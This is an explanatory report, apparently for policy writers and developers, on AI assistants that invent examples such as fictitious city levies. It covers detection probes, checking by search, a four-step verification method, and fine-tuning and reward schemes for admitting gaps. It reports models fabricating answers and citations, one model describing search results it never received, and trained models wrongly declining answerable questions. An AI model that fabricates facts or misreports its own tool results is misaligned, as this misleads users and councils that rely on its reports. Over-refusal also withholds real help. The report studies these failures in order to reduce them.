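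A second model can help detect consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. When Tan and colleagues combined a probe on the original model with one on a second model, the scores on consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93. Two models that lack the same fact can fill the gap with different answers, so a different answer from a second assistant may reveal that City C's levy is invented.

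Another approach is to ask about related facts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, propose a score called neighbour-consistency belief. They wrote an average of almost eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts, then asked the model the main question 30 times and each related one 10 times. The score is:

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

p₀ is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same figures for the m related questions. Suppose a model always gives the right start date for City A's levy, and answers three related questions correctly 90%, 80% and 40% of the time. The score is 1 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4)^(1/3), or 0.66. If the last figure were 10%, the score would drop to 0.42, even though the model still gave the right date every time.

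The researchers used the score to predict which correct answers a model would keep when given misleading information. They first tested a Qwen3 model on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, and its accuracy fell to 34% when the prompt contained misleading material. In one case, the model abandoned a correct name after seeing other AI agents agree on a wrong one. In a later test with milder interference, accuracy fell by 18% for the facts with the highest scores and by 29% for those with the lowest.

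This does not mean the score can detect consistent errors. Xu and colleagues tested it on facts the model already had right, and calculating it requires the correct answers, which a writer checking City C doesn't have. The writer could instead check whether the answers to related questions agree with each other. If the model always gives 2019 for the start of the levy but names a different charge and different hours each time, the date looks doubtful. This check is untested, and it would also raise false alarms about real schemes when the model knows only the main facts.

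The experiment also suggests that arguing with the assistant is an unreliable way to test an example. If a writer claims that colleagues remember a different city and the assistant agrees, City A may still be a real example.

### How many flags are right

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the examples it flags. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 examples in its old briefings, of which 100 are invented. Its detector catches 70% of the invented ones and wrongly flags 10% of the real ones, rates close to those the best probes achieved on long answers. It then flags 70 invented examples and 90 real ones, so only 44% of its flags are correct.

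The result depends heavily on how common invented examples are:

| Invented examples per 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | Invented examples without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 112 | 14 (12.5%) | 6 |
| 100 | 160 | 70 (44%) | 30 |
| 300 | 280 | 210 (75%) | 90 |

In the top row, seven of every eight flags are false alarms. In the bottom row, most flags are right, but one in eight unflagged examples is invented. The bottom row may be closer to the situation of a team looking for obscure municipal pilots.

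A detector can have a high AUC even if most of its flags are wrong, because AUC doesn't depend on how rare invented items are. The simplest detector that Gupta and Buscaldi tested had an AUC of 0.90 for finding where hallucinations began in text from one small model, but only about 2.4% of the tokens were such starting points. At the detector's usual setting, 32% of its flags were right, and it found 39% of the starting points.

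False alarms can also inflate estimates of how common invented examples are. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in AI survey papers were fabricated. A re-audit of 50 surveys put the rate at about 0.14% and traced the earlier figure to errors in extracting and classifying references. The study checked references against outside records, not a model's own signals, but any detector of a rare fault can produce the same kind of overestimate.

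If the organisation deleted everything its detector flagged, it would lose 90 real precedents to remove 70 invented ones. The flags are more useful for deciding what to check first. By checking the 160 flagged precedents, staff would find 70 of the 100 invented ones, whereas 160 chosen at random would contain about 16. For a new briefing with three precedents, the detector saves little work, because someone can check all three.

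## Checking an example by search

Many assistants can now search the web before they answer, which reduces errors but still leaves many. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 950 difficult questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by further questions. Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the best result in the test, but it still made things up in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. One programming question asked for five software libraries that do a particular job, which is much like asking for three cities with a particular policy.

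### When a miss looks like a hit

A search tool returns the passages that best match a query, even if none of them answers it. An assistant searching for City C's night delivery levy might get City C's loading bay rules, a news story about City A's levy and a consultant's page on lorry charges. Nothing in these results shows that the search has failed, and the assistant could easily combine them into a description of a made-up levy for City C.

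Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when a search tool reports that it has found nothing. They took 557 trivia questions that an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages could answer. They ran each question once with the full index and once after removing the articles that supplied the answer and any other passage containing it. In the second run, a model could answer correctly only from memory.

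The test covered seven agents, models that can search several times before answering. Three of them, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, abstained on only 24.4% of the questions whose answers were missing, and got 64.5% wrong. Across the agents, about two thirds of the wrong answers repeated words from an irrelevant passage.

The researchers then had the tool respond to these searches in five other ways. For the same three agents, the average results were:

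| What the tool returned | Abstention |
|---|---|
| The usual passages | 24.4% |
| The usual passages, with a warning of low confidence | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A code meaning "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code, with an explanation that the index may lack the answer | 83.7% |
| The code and explanation, with advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

The warning made little difference while the irrelevant passages were still there. With the explained refusal, wrong answers fell to 10.5%.

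The explained refusal raised abstention by the stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, only from 1.4% to 3.2%, because they answered from memory instead. They were right about 39% of the time and wrong 35 to 47% of the time, depending on the model and question set, though the automatic scoring may have marked some correct answers as wrong. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, abstained less than 1% of the time. When it gave a wrong answer after a refusal, its reasoning usually described search results it had never received.

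For Sonnet and Opus, an instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer puts before every conversation, worked better than the tool's refusal. Telling them to answer "unknown" unless the results contained evidence raised their abstention rate to 17.3%. The same instruction raised the rate for the other three agents to 32.3%, a smaller increase than the refusal produced. An organisation that sets up its own assistant could use both, but it still should not expect a strong model to stop whenever a search fails.

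Answering from memory is a greater risk for local policy than these results suggest. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of models that answer from a supplied collection of documents, calls any answer the collection doesn't support a grounding violation, even if it is true. Tests on well-known facts tend to hide such violations because the model's memory of those facts is often right, but its memory is much less likely to be right about a small town's lorry charges.

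The tool in the main experiment also had an unrealistic advantage, since the researchers told it which questions no longer had answers. A real tool would have to infer this from the passages it found. Simple detectors missed most of the failed searches by Qwen3-8B, and across the agents they wrongly refused at least one search on 1 to 23% of the answerable questions. A language model that judged the passages caught more failures, but its rate of wrongful refusal was 16 to 58%. An assistant that obeys a wrongful refusal may leave out a real example, such as City A.

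### How searching can undo a correct refusal

A model that would have declined a question may answer it after searching. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HopRefusalBench* with 889 questions of two to five steps, where one step made the question unanswerable. That step might contain a false assumption, ask for something nobody knows or leave out a necessary detail. A similar policy question would be "Who chairs the company that collects City C's night levy?"

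Ten models answered with and without a tool that searched Wikipedia. Xie, Sun and colleagues counted a response as correct only if the model declined, asked for clarification or qualified its answer for the right reason. Search lowered the share of correct responses for nine of the ten models. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Correct, without search | Correct, with search | Answered anyway, without search | Answered anyway, with search | Ran out of searches |
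|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 68.8% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 74.6% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

The best model with search was right only 42.9% of the time. Depending on the model, search overturned 20.4 to 67.3% of the refusals that had been correct without it, and corrected only 4.2 to 16.9% of the other responses.

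With search, the share of questions answered as if nothing were wrong rose for only two of the ten models, so these figures don't show that search generally made the models invent more. Many of the lost refusals came from models that used up their eight searches and then gave no answer, which would frustrate a writer but wouldn't put a false example into the briefing.

Qwen3.5-397B also did better when the faulty step came last, answering 55.4% of questions correctly, compared with 29.6% when the faulty step came first. This supports the earlier advice to ask first whether an example exists.

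Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) used simpler questions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Half of their 1,188 questions had an answer, and the other half were similar but had none. Across nine models, search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered how often the models correctly declined to answer the others from 54.7% to 47.7% on average.

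Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention score fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 percentage points on average, though one of them improved slightly. For most models in this study, search brought a large gain on real answers and a small loss on abstention. A writer whose requests mostly have no real example to find would still be worse off with search.

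The study also suggests that models often fail to abstain because of the documents they find. Six models correctly abstained only 16 to 20% of the time when every relevant document they found pointed towards an answer, but 89 to 99% of the time when every such document indicated that there was no answer. Only 13 to 22% of the documents found for unanswerable questions indicated this. Policy searches probably have the same problem, because councils announce the charges they introduce but rarely publish a page about a charge they don't have.

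Telling the six models that declining was a valid response raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 69.9%. In another experiment, a run of answerable questions made GPT-4o-mini less likely to abstain later in the conversation. It may therefore help to check a doubtful example in a new conversation and to tell the assistant that finding nothing is an acceptable result.

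### A check in four steps

Whoever does the searching, these four questions separate most of the errors described so far:

1. Does the named thing exist? Look for a page from the organisation that runs it, or from someone who has dealt with it directly. A page that only mentions the name is weak evidence.
2. Does it have the required feature? Write the feature down before searching, so that the results don't change what counts. For the levy, it is a charge on lorries that unload in the city centre at night.
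3. Does an independent source say so? Find out where each source got its information. Three news articles that rely on one press release count as one source.
4. Does the cited page support the claim? Open the page, find the sentence and compare the place, date and figures with those in the draft.

City B passes the first step because its council has an official page on night deliveries, which a search for "City B night delivery levy" would probably find. It fails the second step because the page describes a ban, with no option to pay to unload. The writer can still mention City B as a city that restricts night deliveries with a ban rather than a levy. The Quiet Kerb Partnership and City C's levy both fail the first step, although City C is real.

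The check has to cover the whole sentence, as the City A example shows. The city's levy exists, applies to the right lorries and appears in independent reports, but nobody measured the claimed 30% fall in noise complaints. If the writer checks only the levy, the invented figure stays in the draft.

The fourth step can fail even when the source is real and the reference is accurate. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. But it described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although the test's questions must have answers that don't change over time.

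A search engine's short extract is often not enough to check an example. It may omit the sentence that supports a true claim, or contain an ambiguous phrase that seems to support a false one. Fan and colleagues compared three automated judges with human checkers on about 120 claims. Their own judge, which could open the full source, agreed with the humans on 87.9% of decisions about content. An OpenAI system with web search agreed on 84.9%, and a common method that reads only extracts agreed on 81.8%. The gap between the highest and lowest is only seven or eight claims. Even the best judge disagreed with the humans on about one claim in eight, so an assistant can find the relevant passage, but a person should still read it.

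Figures need particular care. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) examined a 780-page report on the finances of the Indian state of Gujarat, whose tables give amounts in either lakh (hundred thousands) or crore (ten millions). The heading that states the unit was typically 13 lines above the figure, so a search tool that cuts the report into short passages can separate the two. An assistant could then overstate or understate a scheme's revenue by a factor of a hundred.

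A page can also support a claim without being a good source for it. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations by models with search, graded how faithfully answers reflected their sources and put 24.5% of citations in its "Fabricated" class. Roughly another 20% had other faults, which could include a source that didn't suit the user's purpose. An advertisement from a company that sells toll cameras would be such a source for City C's levy. The third step should catch it, because the company has an interest in claiming the city as a customer.

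If a link is dead, the writer can look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats a dead link as out of date if the archive has a copy and as invented if it never had one. That rule makes sense when counting many links, but it is less safe for a single page from a small council, because the archive doesn't save every page.

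Sometimes the quickest check is to ask the person or organisation named. The Parliament of South Australia (2025) recorded such a check of references given to one of its committees. The links failed or led to unrelated articles. One cited paper wasn't in the journal issue given for it, and its supposed author, a marine scientist, confirmed in writing that she hadn't written it. A council officer in City C could settle the question of the levy just as firmly.

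A full check takes time, but it is manageable for a short list. The human checkers in HalluHard took around ten hours to check about 120 claims, or about five minutes per claim, including reading the academic papers behind them. A local precedent in another language could take much longer.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against some examples than others. A national road charge would appear in laws, news reports and official statistics, so finding no trace of one is strong evidence that it doesn't exist. A town's six-month pilot may appear only in scanned minutes that no search engine has indexed, or under a local name that the writer doesn't know.

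Let p be the chance, before searching, that the example is real, and s the chance that the search would find it if it were. If a search never finds an invented example, the chance that the example is real after an empty result is:

p × (1 − s) ÷ [p × (1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the writer thinks City C's levy is as likely to be real as not, so p is 0.5. If the search would find nine in ten real schemes of this kind, an empty result lowers the chance that the levy is real to about 9%. If it would find only three in ten, the chance is still about 41%.

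A writer can roughly estimate s by running the same kind of search on ten small schemes already known from council papers. If the search finds only three, the writer can then try the local language, the council's website and the term local officials use, before contacting the council.

A search can fail to find a reference that is real. In the re-audit of 50 AI survey papers mentioned earlier, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* examined 138 references that a second automated search had failed to find. Only seven were fabricated. The largest group, 57 references, were items such as technical reports, theses and blog posts, which academic indexes often leave out. Policy writers rely heavily on this kind of material.

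If the search finds nothing, the writer can leave City C out without settling the question, because the briefing would have no source for it. But the empty result doesn't justify telling the council that no other city has a levy.

### When a search finds an invented example

The formula assumes that nobody has published the invented example. Once someone has, a search can find it and appear to confirm it. This happened with the KPMG report, as newspapers repeated some of its claims and chatbots cited it.

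False material can also reach lawmakers through parliamentary submissions. Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026), a Canadian article about an investigation by The Guardian, reports that at least 39 documents submitted to Australian parliamentarians misstated research or invented references. Separately, Downie's *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (2026) describes a Senate inquiry into climate misinformation that received submissions containing fake AI-generated content.

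Parliaments often publish the submissions they receive, so an invented case study can appear on an official website, where a writer or an assistant may trust it too much. The web address shows only that someone sent the document to parliament. The writer still has to check where the document's author found the example.

Invented examples that are published could also reach future models directly through training. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of false citations, warns that models trained on papers with invented references may reproduce them, but it doesn't measure this risk. If this happens, several assistants could give the same invented example because they learned it from the same document, so agreement between models would be weaker evidence that an example is real.

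The third step is the main protection against this. If every page about City C's levy relies on one consultant's report, the pages together are no better evidence than the report alone. A council vote, a published tariff or a haulier's account of paying the charge would be much better evidence, because the people behind those sources knew about the levy independently of the report.

### What automated citation checkers can do

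An organisation with many old briefings may want software to do part of this work. The re-audit of AI surveys is a more useful guide than the very high accuracy reported by companies that sell citation checkers, because its author was correcting his own mistake and had no checker to sell. He looked up 9,012 references in several academic databases, then reviewed the doubtful ones by hand with help from an AI assistant.

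The first automated pass flagged 49 possible fabrications, of which only 5 were actually fabricated. It missed 8 of the 13 fabrications that the author eventually found, because their titles resembled those of real works and the software had classed them as partial matches.

Nine of the 13 combined real and invented details. One used the name of a real method, ContrastiveMix, but listed the wrong authors and changed the paper's subject. Two others had the correct identifying number for the work they distorted, so a checker that only looked up the number would have approved them. Software that compared the authors' names flagged only two of the nine. City C's levy also combines real and invented details.

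*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, also found that most suspicious references were genuine but had mismatched details or ordinary citation errors. Manual checks did confirm 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers.

Neither study tested the commercial checkers, which may do better. Both dealt with academic papers, which are listed in large public catalogues. Council minutes and consultants' reports often have no such catalogue, so a checker for policy briefings would probably raise more false alarms. Even a checker that made no mistakes about references would leave most of the four steps undone.

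## Fine-tuning models on examples of admitting the gap

A search can catch an invented example only after the assistant has written it. Developers can also train the model to invent fewer examples by fine-tuning it on requests it cannot meet, each paired with a reply that admits it can't. This makes such replies more probable. Researchers have tested this mainly on trivia, exam questions and arithmetic, and nobody seems to have tried it on policy precedents.

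### The basic recipe

The best-known early version is *R-Tuning* (2023), by Zhang, Diao and colleagues. They asked a model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the answer key. They then fine-tuned it on the same questions, adding "I am sure" after the answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

In the main version of their method, Zhang and colleagues keep the correct answer before "I am unsure", so the model is also trained to give answers it could not produce beforehand. They tried another version that replaces the answer with the expression of uncertainty, which suits policy examples better because it gives the writer no name to paste.

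On three sets of unanswerable questions, some about made-up concepts, their models declined to answer 87 to 99% of the time, compared with 1 to 35% for the same models after ordinary fine-tuning. These sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that always declined would get a perfect score. A better test is whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On two other sets of questions, about subjects left out of the training, the largest model scored 77 out of 100 on this measure for both sets, compared with 64 and 67 after ordinary fine-tuning. Results for the two smaller models were mixed.

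In *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), Yang, Chern and colleagues had a model answer each of 8,000 trivia questions ten times and compared several ways of turning the answers into training examples. The simplest method keeps a right answer if there is one, and uses an apology for not knowing only when all ten are wrong. A second method keeps a right answer and adds a statement of how confident the model should be. A third uses all ten attempts but replaces each wrong answer with an admission of not knowing, so if three are right, the model trains on three right answers and seven admissions.

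The table shows how a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did on new trivia questions and on questions people had typed into a search engine. "Gaps admitted" is the share of questions the model declined, out of those that neither it nor the original model got right. "Answers withheld" is the share it declined, out of those the original model got right.

| Method | Gaps admitted, trivia | Answers withheld, trivia | Gaps admitted, search questions | Answers withheld, search questions |
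|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, no training | 34% | 13% | 20% | 5% |
| Right answer or apology | 48% | 10% | 31% | 10% |
| Confidence stated in words | 59% | 11% | 51% | 14% |
| All ten attempts | 68% | 16% | 65% | 24% |

Without any of these methods, the model admitted almost no gaps. On trivia, the first two kinds of training worked better than the instruction on both measures. The third led the model to admit the most gaps but also to withhold the most answers, especially on the search questions.

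### Why the labels must follow the model's knowledge

The right target reply to a request for an example depends on what the model has already learned. Training a model to reply "I know of none" teaches it to withhold a real example if it has learned about City A's levy, while training it to reply "City A" teaches it to name a city without any basis if it hasn't. A developer therefore can't simply reuse one model's training set for the next model.

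Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the harm of teaching a model answers it doesn't know. They asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 each question 170 times and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on true answers, varying the share of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts slowly, so stopping early avoided most of the damage. But when Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on unknown facts until it had learned them all, it got just 56% right on facts that the original model had reliably known. A model whose training was stopped early still got 96% of them right. Training to the end also made the model worse at kinds of fact that were not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues think the model was learning to give answers that its existing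 knowledge didn't support.

Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" largely prevented this. In a training set that was half unknown facts, the change had these effects on 100 test questions:

| Target reply for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The model gave far fewer wrong answers, but it also lost about one in six of its right ones.

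In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a model facing an unfamiliar question falls back on the kind of reply it learned to give to unfamiliar questions in training. In one multiple-choice experiment with Llama 2 7B, the answer to every unfamiliar training question was B or C. After training, the model's guesses on other unfamiliar questions shifted towards B and C.

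They also trained the model on three versions of a trivia set. The model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions declined more often instead. The third version had just as many "I don't know" replies, but they were not tied to unfamiliar questions, and how often the resulting model declined did not depend on how familiar a question was. The number of admissions in a training set therefore matters less than which questions they answer.

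A think tank that fine-tunes an assistant on its old briefings could make it more likely to invent precedents, even if every precedent in the briefings is true. Many of the local ones will be new to the model, and learning to name them could make it readier to name others that aren't real. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also cites evidence that newly learned names become more probable in unrelated contexts, so a city from a briefing on another subject might turn up in an answer about housing. Giving the assistant the briefings as documents to read, instead of training it on them, would avoid both problems.

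Specialised fine-tuning can also undo a model's earlier training in admitting gaps. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) concludes that such a model can still recognise what it does and doesn't know but no longer expresses this properly. If so, the damage may be fairly easy to repair, and the paper proposes restoring a small set of the model's neurons.

"I don't know" labels can also go out of date during training. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on the questions the model answered best, and its answers improved on 69% of the questions it had usually got wrong. A label from before the training may then teach the model to withhold an answer it can now give. A developer can reduce this problem by retesting the model after a first round of training and correcting the labels.

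### Newer methods

A single answer is a crude measure of what a model knows, since the model can guess correctly or miss a question it usually gets right. To remove doubtful cases, An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trained a probe like those described earlier to separate questions a model could answer from those it couldn't. They then fine-tuned the model on only the quarter of the training questions that the probe classified most clearly.

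With Qwen3-8B, the probe method's combined score for answering and abstaining on trivia was 77.6 out of 100, compared with 75.0 for R-Tuning. A much simpler filter, which kept only questions that the model got right or wrong ten times out of ten, scored 76.2 and so achieved nearly half of the gain over R-Tuning. On three other question sets, the probe method beat R-Tuning by about 5 points with Llama 3 8B and by 0.5 to 3 points with Qwen.

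Gekhman and colleagues found a reason to keep some doubtful cases. Training on facts the model sometimes got right led to 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. The two findings are compatible if doubtful cases are useful when paired with the right answer but harmful when paired with an admission. No experiment has compared the two pairings directly.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, needed only one training problem and no written reply. The problem is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, but the initial price per minute is missing. Small Qwen3 models often mention such an omission in their reasoning, then assume a price and answer anyway.

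The researchers used two copies of the same model and instructed only one to abstain if the question was unanswerable. The copy without the instruction wrote 32 attempts at the question, and the training moved its probabilities for each token towards those of the instructed copy. They repeated this ten times.

Qwen3-4B handled 86% of unanswerable test questions correctly, up from 47%. The figure was 75% with the instruction alone and 77% with training on about 1,100 problems. The model wrongly declined 3.2% of answerable questions, up from none. When the researchers put the missing price back into the training problem, the gain disappeared. The method worked less well on the smallest model, where the instruction alone did better.

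These results are impressive, but the gap was visible in the question. It may be much harder to use one example to teach a model to notice a gap in its memory.

### Learning from pairs of replies

In preference training, the model learns from pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. For the three-city request, the preferred reply could be "City A has a night levy on lorries. I don't know of a second or third city." The rejected one could list Cities A, B and C as if all three had the levy.

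*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes a common method called direct preference optimisation. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

gap = log P(preferred reply) − log P(rejected reply)

margin = gap in the trained model − gap in the original model

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

P is the probability a model gives to a whole reply, β scales the margin, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by increasing the margin.

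Suppose the original model assigns the invented list 55 times the probability of the honest reply, so the honest reply's natural log-probability is about 4 lower. If training narrows that gap to 1, the margin is 3. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55, but the invented list is still 2.7 times as probable. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that the honest reply has become more probable than the invented list, so a developer has to check what the model writes.

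If the preferred reply were always an admission, the model could learn to decline everything. Some pairs therefore need a preferred reply that gives real examples. If a user asks for three cities that charge cars to enter their centres, the preferred reply would list London, Stockholm and Milan, and the rejected one would say that the assistant knows of none.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses a similar rule for legal questions. The rule ranks an attempted answer above an abstention if the supplied material contains the answer, and below it otherwise. When the assistant can meet only part of a request, a developer could pair the same preferred reply with two rejected ones, the padded list and "I know of none". The model would then learn to give only City A.

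The rejected replies should come from the model itself, so that the training targets errors it makes. *MoHoBench* (2025) did this for models that answer questions about images. It paired their dishonest replies with honest ones from stronger models, and mixed in an equal amount of other data to keep the models from refusing too often. One model's honesty score on unanswerable questions rose from 13 to 97, while its score on a general test fell only from 53.2 to 52.6.

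The preferred replies also need to be written carefully. If a person writes one that names an obscure town the model never learned about, the pair may teach the habit Gekhman and colleagues warned about, though they did not test preference training.

### A proposed training set for policy examples

The following set of 1,000 requests is a proposal, not a published method, and nobody has trained a model on it. A version used for training would name real places instead of Cities A and C.

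| Kind of request | Example | Target reply | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known programme | Name a city that charges cars to enter its centre. | London does. | 400 |
| Rare programme that the model knows | Name a town that charges cars on market days. | The name of the town | 100 |
| Rare programme that the model doesn't know | The same kind of request | I don't know of a town that does this. | 100 |
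| Non-existent body | What does the Quiet Kerb Partnership do? | I don't know of a body with that name. | 100 |
| Real organisation, invented programme | How much does City C charge lorries at night? | I don't know of a night charge in City C. | 150 |
| Request that can be met only in part | Name three cities with a night delivery levy. | City A has one. I don't know of a second or third. | 150 |

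The developer would sort the rare programmes by giving the model each request ten times and checking the answers against council records. Requests with at least nine correct answers would go in the second row, and those with none would go in the third. The first version can leave out requests with one to eight correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting questions by how much the model's answers varied, without checking whether they were right. That would save work, but it would count an error the model always repeats as knowledge.

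Some towns will be hard to classify because the model recognises the scheme when someone names it but never produces it when asked for an example. Training the model to answer "I don't know of a town that does this" could make it even less likely to produce the scheme, so these requests are also best left out of the training set.

For the fourth row, the developer could recombine parts of real names, as in PhantomBench, and check the results against a reference list, as *HalluLens* does for animals, plants and medicines. There is no complete list of policy bodies, but checking charity and company registers would catch some accidental matches. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) screened invented place names with a geographical database and web searches, but could not guarantee that a model had never seen them.

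The replies therefore use "I don't know of" rather than "there is no such body". *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gives an example of a false denial from the video game Minecraft. When asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game". The item was real, but newer than the documents the model could search. An assistant could wrongly deny that a city's new levy exists for the same reason.

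Invented programmes should appear only in requests and rejected replies, never in made-up articles that describe them as real. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured how well a model distinguished real things from fictional ones by comparing the probabilities it assigned to each being real. The difference fell from 0.94 to 0.62 after training on documents that described nonexistent things as fact.

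Half of the proposed replies contain no admission, but the right balance is uncertain. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions about dates and periods. A model trained with 12.4% unanswerable questions largely ignored the option to abstain, and one trained with 50% always abstained. *Abstain-R1* (2026) nevertheless used a roughly equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions in its first stage of training, before adding scored rewards. The developer would have to try several mixes and test each on requests not used in training.

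### Does the model learn a judgement or a habit?

A model trained on this set could learn to admit a gap when asked about lorries, or to use the phrase "I don't know of" more often. Either way, it would look honest in a test that resembled its training without having learned to detect gaps in its knowledge.

Good evidence supports this objection. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) found that training on honest replies often carried over poorly to new material. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the easier of their two sets of time questions, then tested it on other subjects. On a general knowledge exam, its correct abstentions rose from 17 to 42, out of about 240 unanswerable questions, but its false abstentions rose from 60 to 92. The model seems to have learned mostly to abstain more. The results were better on a reading test, where it could see that the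 passage lacked the answer. There it made 869 more correct abstentions and 311 more false ones.

Other results suggest that a model can learn more than a habit of declining. A model trained on trivia with Yang and colleagues' confidence method declined 80% of questions about scientific papers too recent for it to have seen, but only 4% of questions it could probably answer. The two sets covered different subjects, so the model may have been reacting partly to how obscure the questions looked. Their search questions are a stricter test because the known and unknown ones came from the same source. The model declined 51% of the unknown questions and 14% of the known ones.

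Training a model on Li and Gu's single arithmetic problem, about the price of a phone call, also improved its abstention in history and graduate-level science. That problem could hardly have taught the model what is unknown in those subjects. More likely, the model could already recognise missing information and the training made it act on this. That would also explain why an ordinary instruction to abstain achieved much of the same effect.

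The training probably transfers least well to requests about invented programmes at real organisations. Qwen3-8B, trained with An and colleagues' probe method, declined 94.5% of questions about artificial things but only 67.6% of questions that contradicted common sense about real ones. An and colleagues suggest that familiar subjects make a model overconfident, which fits the earlier finding that recognising a name can stop a model from refusing. The proposed set therefore has more requests about City C's levy than about the Quiet Kerb Partnership.

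The set should also include pairs of requests that differ only in the place, such as "How much does City A charge lorries at night?" and the same question about City C, so that the model can't choose its reply based on the topic or the wording. To test this, a developer could leave a whole policy area, such as housing, out of the set and train a second copy of the model with the same admissions attached to random requests. If both copies declined the same housing requests, the training would have taught a habit. If the first copy declined mainly when it had no real example and the second did not, the first would have learned something about its own knowledge.

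### The cost in real examples

Even a model that has learned to judge when to admit a gap will sometimes withhold real examples. Suppose a team makes 100 requests, and the assistant has no real example for 20 of them. At the rates Yang and colleagues found for the confidence method on search questions, the assistant would admit about 10 of the 20 gaps and withhold about 11 of the 80 real examples. At Li and Gu's rates for Qwen3-4B, a trained assistant would admit about 8 more gaps than before training and withhold fewer than 3 real examples. Neither study used policy requests, and Li and Gu's rates are probably optimistic because their questions showed what was missing.

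Developers can reduce the loss by including more requests that the model should answer, but An and colleagues found that this also led to more wrong answers. They conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can't eliminate both errors at once. This fine-tuning need not harm other abilities much. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate their models' help with tasks such as summaries and creative writing, the average fell only from 8.62 to 8.61 out of 10 with the confidence method.

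A briefing writer can usually fix a missing example more easily than an invented one, because the writer knows where to look further when the assistant admits it has none to give. This holds as long as the assistant doesn't claim that no example exists.

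## Rewarding models for knowing when to abstain

Fine-tuning requires a reply for the model to copy, while reinforcement learning needs only a score. The model makes several attempts at a request, a grader scores each one, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. Whether the model learns to admit that it has no real example therefore depends on how such admissions score compared with invented examples. The experiments so far have used trivia, encyclopedia questions and mathematics rather than policy examples.

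### A penalty for wrong answers

Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess may earn a point and an admission never does. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, based on a threshold t that says how sure the model should be before it answers. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). If p is the chance of being right, the average score for answering is:

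p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p, the model's probability of being right, is greater than t, so answering is better than abstaining only in that case.

With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The 2025 version of the paper misprints this as 2. Suppose an assistant has a 20% chance of being right that City C has a night delivery levy. Naming City C scores 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average, so the assistant should abstain. With a 90% chance, naming it scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average, so the assistant should answer.

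Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and none for an error leads to the same choices. The idea comes from school exams. Some Indian entrance exams deduct points for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to.

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. A writer collecting leads for a colleague to check might accept 0.5, where one invented city cancels out one real one. For text that goes to a council unchecked, 0.9 might be better, since the penalty for an invented city is then 9 points.

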